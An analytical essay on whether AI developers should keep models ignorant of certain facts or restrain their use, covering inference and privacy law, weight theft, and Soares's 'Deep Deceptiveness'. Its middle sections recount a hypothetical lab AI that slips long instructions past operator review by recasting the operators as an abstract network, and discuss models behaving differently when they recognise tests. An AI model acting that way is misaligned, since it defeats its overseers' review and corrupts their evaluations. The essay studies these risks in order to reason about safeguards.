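Developers can wrong people even if a model's activations can't. *Can Beliefs Wrong?* (Basu, 2018) describes Kate Nolfi's argument that people are partly responsible for beliefs they don't choose, because they can control what information reaches them, as teachers do when they anonymise exams before marking them. On these grounds, a company that collects more about its users than a task requires may owe them an apology, whatever its model represents.

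### Privacy and the law

Mainz (2022) also defends Premise 3 directly. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* argues that someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Smith doesn't know that this implies kidney failure and wouldn't want Tom to know about it, but Tom infers it. Mainz thinks Tom has violated no right, because every step he took was legitimate. He draws the same conclusion about a man who trains a machine-learning model on public data and uses it to predict his neighbour's vote from the neighbour's pickup truck.

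The principle is narrower than it looks. If Tom had asked about the dialysis to trick Smith into revealing his condition, he might not have obtained the information legitimately. The principle also doesn't entitle Tom to tell Smith's employer. A user who describes symptoms to a chatbot presumably wants it to draw medical conclusions, so the principle fits that case well. It fits worse if the user was asking for help with a letter and didn't know that it revealed an illness.

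European law restricts some inferences directly. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act (2024), whose bans have applied since February 2025, prohibits supplying or using AI systems to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also prohibits systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A company can break these rules even if nobody is harmed.

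These bans hardly affect a chatbot that reads text. The rule on sorting people covers only biometric data, and the European Commission interpreted the rule on emotions the same way in its 2025 guidelines. The emotion ban covers a system that infers an employee's mood from how they type, but not one that infers it from the wording of an email.

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts the processing of data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, political opinions or health, among other things. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of a Lithuanian official's partner could fall under these restrictions, because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation. In 2024 it held that customers' online orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data, even though some customers might be buying for someone else.

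An ordinary fact can therefore receive special protection because of what someone could infer from it. It is less clear how the law applies to a pattern of activations that exists for a fraction of a second, and Mainz notes a legal debate about whether privacy law should cover inferences. A developer can't rely on restraint alone to meet its legal duties, since the law may apply before the model says anything. Keeping the model ignorant wouldn't be enough either, because the company would still hold the messages.

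### Representations that outlast the model's restraint

A representation that is harmless today can do harm later. Someone may steal the model's weights, a customer may train it further, or the developer may give it new tools. Restraint that depends on the developer's filters disappears as soon as the weights leave the developer's computers. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone steals them. Over five years, the chance of at least one theft is

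$$1-0.98^{5}\approx 9.6\%$$

For knowledge that could help kill many people, even a small yearly risk is a strong reason not to rely on restraint. Someone who steals a model that never had the knowledge gets much less, although they can still try to add the knowledge themselves.

The risk is different for facts about users. The model's estimate of who a user is exists only while it processes the conversation, so stealing the weights doesn't reveal it. The risk comes from what the company keeps, such as chat logs, stored activations, or notes that a memory feature carries between conversations. A company that saves activations to check for unwanted inferences could end up with a record of those inferences.

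Premise 3 can survive these objections if it is broadened to cover more outputs: an inference does harm only through the outputs of the model, or of any later system or person that gets its weights or records. This version is much more plausible, but it makes premise 4 harder to defend, because the developer has to restrain systems that it doesn't control. Anyone who accepts Basu's objection also still has a reason to avoid unnecessary inferences about people, even when no output depends on them.

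### Deep deceptiveness

The evidence for premise 4 is mixed. Developers can block statements about forbidden subjects quite reliably, but leaks and silent actions take many comparisons to find, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In "Deep Deceptiveness" (2023), Soares gives a reason to expect that restraint will get harder as systems become more capable.

He addresses people who hope to train an AI system never to deceive its operators. He points out that deceptiveness is not a simple property of a thought. If a system has a goal that its operators would obstruct, then it is a fact about the world that deceiving them would help, just as it is a fact that the Earth is round. A system that is good at finding and exploiting useful facts may find this one by many routes.

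Soares tells a story about a system that designs biology experiments for a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it against deception, so it has internal mechanisms that shut down any thought that looks like the start of a deceptive plan. The story goes as follows:

1. The system prepares an unusually long set of instructions and checks what could go wrong. Past records show that long instructions lead to delays. Extrapolating, it estimates a chance of more than 1% that these would block the laboratory for 200 years. The real cause of the delays is that the operators stop to review long instructions.
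2. The system can't think about avoiding the review, because that thought would count as deceptive. It can still look for patterns in the delays. It finds that they depend on how novel the instructions are and on what kinds of questions the operators ask that day.
3. Its next thoughts come too close to deception and shut down. A part of the system that looks for faults notices that the work has stalled. It tries a standard remedy, which is to translate the problem into an abstract network of points and weighted connections.
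4. The system has used such networks for strategy games and for routing messages, so the mechanisms against deception don't recognise the operators in this form. A search of the network produces a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so small requests before the long one.

The plan gets the instructions past the operators, though no single step looked deceptive. Looking for patterns, fixing a stalled process and restating a problem are all useful habits, and training them away would severely limit the system. Developers also can't count on catching a weaker form of the dangerous combination first, because the system may have learned each habit gradually on harmless problems and combined them for the first time here.

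The number of possible combinations makes this worse. A system with 100 problem-solving techniques can apply three in a row in a million (100³) ways, but a developer who tests each technique separately covers only 100 cases.

Soares calls his story unlikely and far too specific. He offers it as one illustration of a general difficulty, so his argument doesn't require any real system to reason in exactly this way. The argument therefore rests on a view of what general problem-solving involves, rather than on observations of a system doing this.

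### Replies to Soares

The most hopeful reply in the discussion is that a system could come to endorse avoiding deception. The system in the story has one goal and a set of reflexes that interfere with it. If honesty were also one of its goals, and remained one after reflection, the system would apply its intelligence to honesty as well. It would look for subtle ways its own plans could mislead the operators, and it would treat finding one as a success.

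Some participants doubted that two such goals could coexist, since the system might drop the one that got in the way of the other. The reply gives a simple counterexample. Suppose *A* measures success in the laboratory, *B* measures honesty, and the system maximises

$$U=\log A+\log B$$

If both depend on effort in the same way, the system does best by dividing its effort equally. It would never give up honesty for the experiments, because *U* falls without limit as *B* approaches zero. So a stable balance is possible, though the example doesn't show how to train a system that has one.

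A critic in the same discussion expects training to produce the reflexes but not the goal. Success in the laboratory is fairly easy to specify and reward, but deception takes so many forms that developers would probably punish a list of its crude signs. A system that later reflected on its reflexes might see them as obstacles. The defender of the reply concedes that punishing deception is a poor plan, partly because it also punishes getting caught, but has no reliable alternative.

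Another participant suggests a detector that judges whole plans, including plans for getting around the detector. People can sometimes do this. For example, if a company's staff refuse to break certain rules, someone might propose describing their task as an abstract search problem and hiring contractors to carry out whatever the search recommends. A colleague who understands what the rules are for could recognize this as a way around them and object. A detector with that much understanding would need most of the system's own intelligence, and making it care about the answer is close to the original problem of giving the system the right goals.

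Soares describes two possible solutions. Developers could make the dangerous fact false by building a system whose goals deception would not serve. However hard it considered the question, such a system would conclude that it shouldn't deceive anyone. Alternatively, they could ensure that the system never combines its habits of thought in a way that finds and exploits the fact. He thinks this would take a deep understanding of how the system reasons. Developers might have to approve the subjects it thinks about and have experts review any clever new combination that suddenly makes success look more likely.

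In related notes, Soares distinguishes a system that fails to notice that deception would help from one that notices but doesn't take advantage of it. These cases correspond closely to ignorance and restraint. He expects both to be hard to maintain, because an ignorant system has to miss a conclusion that many other facts support, while a restrained one has to pass up an advantage that many different plans would secure.

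The argument therefore counts against both restraint and ignorance when developers impose them as prohibitions on a system that would gain by breaking them. It doesn't support premise 4, and it weakens the version of that premise in which training a model to avoid certain thoughts or actions is enough. But it doesn't favor ignorance over restraint.

Restraint even has a modest advantage here. In the story, the developers used their detector to suppress thoughts, and the same content came back in a form the detector couldn't read. Developers who only monitor the thoughts are more likely to see the problem while the system still represents it recognisably. They have to act on what they find without training the model to hide it, which takes discipline under a product deadline.

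The strength of the argument also depends on whether disclosure would advance one of the system's goals. For a chatbot that helps someone plan meals, revealing the user's illness usually wouldn't. The chatbot may leak the illness by accident, but it isn't searching for a way to reveal it, and ordinary training and testing are much better suited to preventing accidental leaks than to stopping a system that searches for ways to leak.

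### Three facts compared

The premises hold better for some facts than for others, so the best goal depends on the fact. The table compares three facts: how to make a pathogen more dangerous, that a user has an undisclosed illness, and that someone is testing the model.

| | Pathogen | Illness | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model gets the fact | A small body of specialised text | The user's messages and general medical knowledge | Clues in the prompt and knowledge of exams, fiction and AI development |
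| What ignorance would cost | Help with some legitimate research | Advice that fits the user | A broad understanding of ordinary text |
| Main danger if restraint fails | Someone uses the knowledge to attack people | An employer, insurer or relative learns of the illness | Developers trust a model that behaves worse in use |
| Would breaking restraint serve the model's own goals? | Usually not, but it serves an attacker's | Usually not | Yes, if its goals conflict with its developers' |
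| Best combination | Ignorance, with restraint as a second defence | Restraint on disclosure, with ignorance in systems that don't need the fact | Realistic tests, no action on the inference, and open disclosure of it |

The argument for restraint is weakest in the pathogen case. Filtering has removed this kind of knowledge from fairly small models with little downside, so premise 2 may be false here. Premise 3 is little reassurance because a restrained model still has the knowledge in its weights, where a thief or a later customer can use it. Very few users need the information, and a developer could keep a separate model for those who do.

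A model kept ignorant of dangerous material still needs filters on requests and replies, because a user or a web search can put the missing knowledge into the prompt. The filters have to recognise that material, but this can be done by a separate classifier that the developer guards and that never writes anything for users. If filtering training data turned out not to work for the largest models, developers would have to rely much more on restraint, and the case for keeping those models' weights secure would become stronger.

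The first two premises are strongest in the case of the illness. The evidence is in the user's own words, and the chatbot is useful because it has the general knowledge that connects symptoms to illnesses. If a user on dialysis asks about painkillers, a safe answer depends on the state of their kidneys, whether or not they have mentioned kidney failure. A ban on acting on that inference could therefore harm the user, even though it is meant to protect them.

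The better rule limits disclosure according to who would learn the fact. The chatbot may take the illness into account to give the user safer advice, and may mention it to them if that helps. It should not reveal the illness to an employer who reads the logs, or let an advertising system use it to choose ads. Mainz's example supports this distinction, since Tom may infer that Smith has kidney failure without being free to tell others.

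Ignorance is a sensible goal for systems that make decisions about the user, because they don't need the fact. A component that screens job applications can work without the medical conversation, and a company can delete that conversation or keep it out of the model's long-term memory. Withholding the information avoids the difficulty of erasing an inference from a system that already has the evidence. It also partly addresses Basu's concern, because fewer systems form a view of the person.

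A developer can't remove the concept of a test from a model that has to understand schools, software and scientific experiments. The developer can make particular tests more realistic without reducing the model's general knowledge, but a more capable model will detect more of the remaining clues that it is being tested.

Some models will recognise some tests anyway, so the developer also needs them not to act on the inference that they are being tested. The developer should want them to disclose this inference, unlike an inference about someone's illness.

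Premise 4 is weakest here, because a model that acts on its recognition of tests can pass the tests meant to check its restraint. The developer needs other evidence, such as from monitoring real use and from experiments that suppress the model's representation of being tested.

Soares's argument also applies most directly to this fact. If a model's goals conflict with its developers', behaving well in tests and differently afterwards would serve those goals, and the model could discover this in many ways. Of his two solutions, making the fact false fits best, because a model whose goals matched its developers' would gain nothing from knowing when they were watching.
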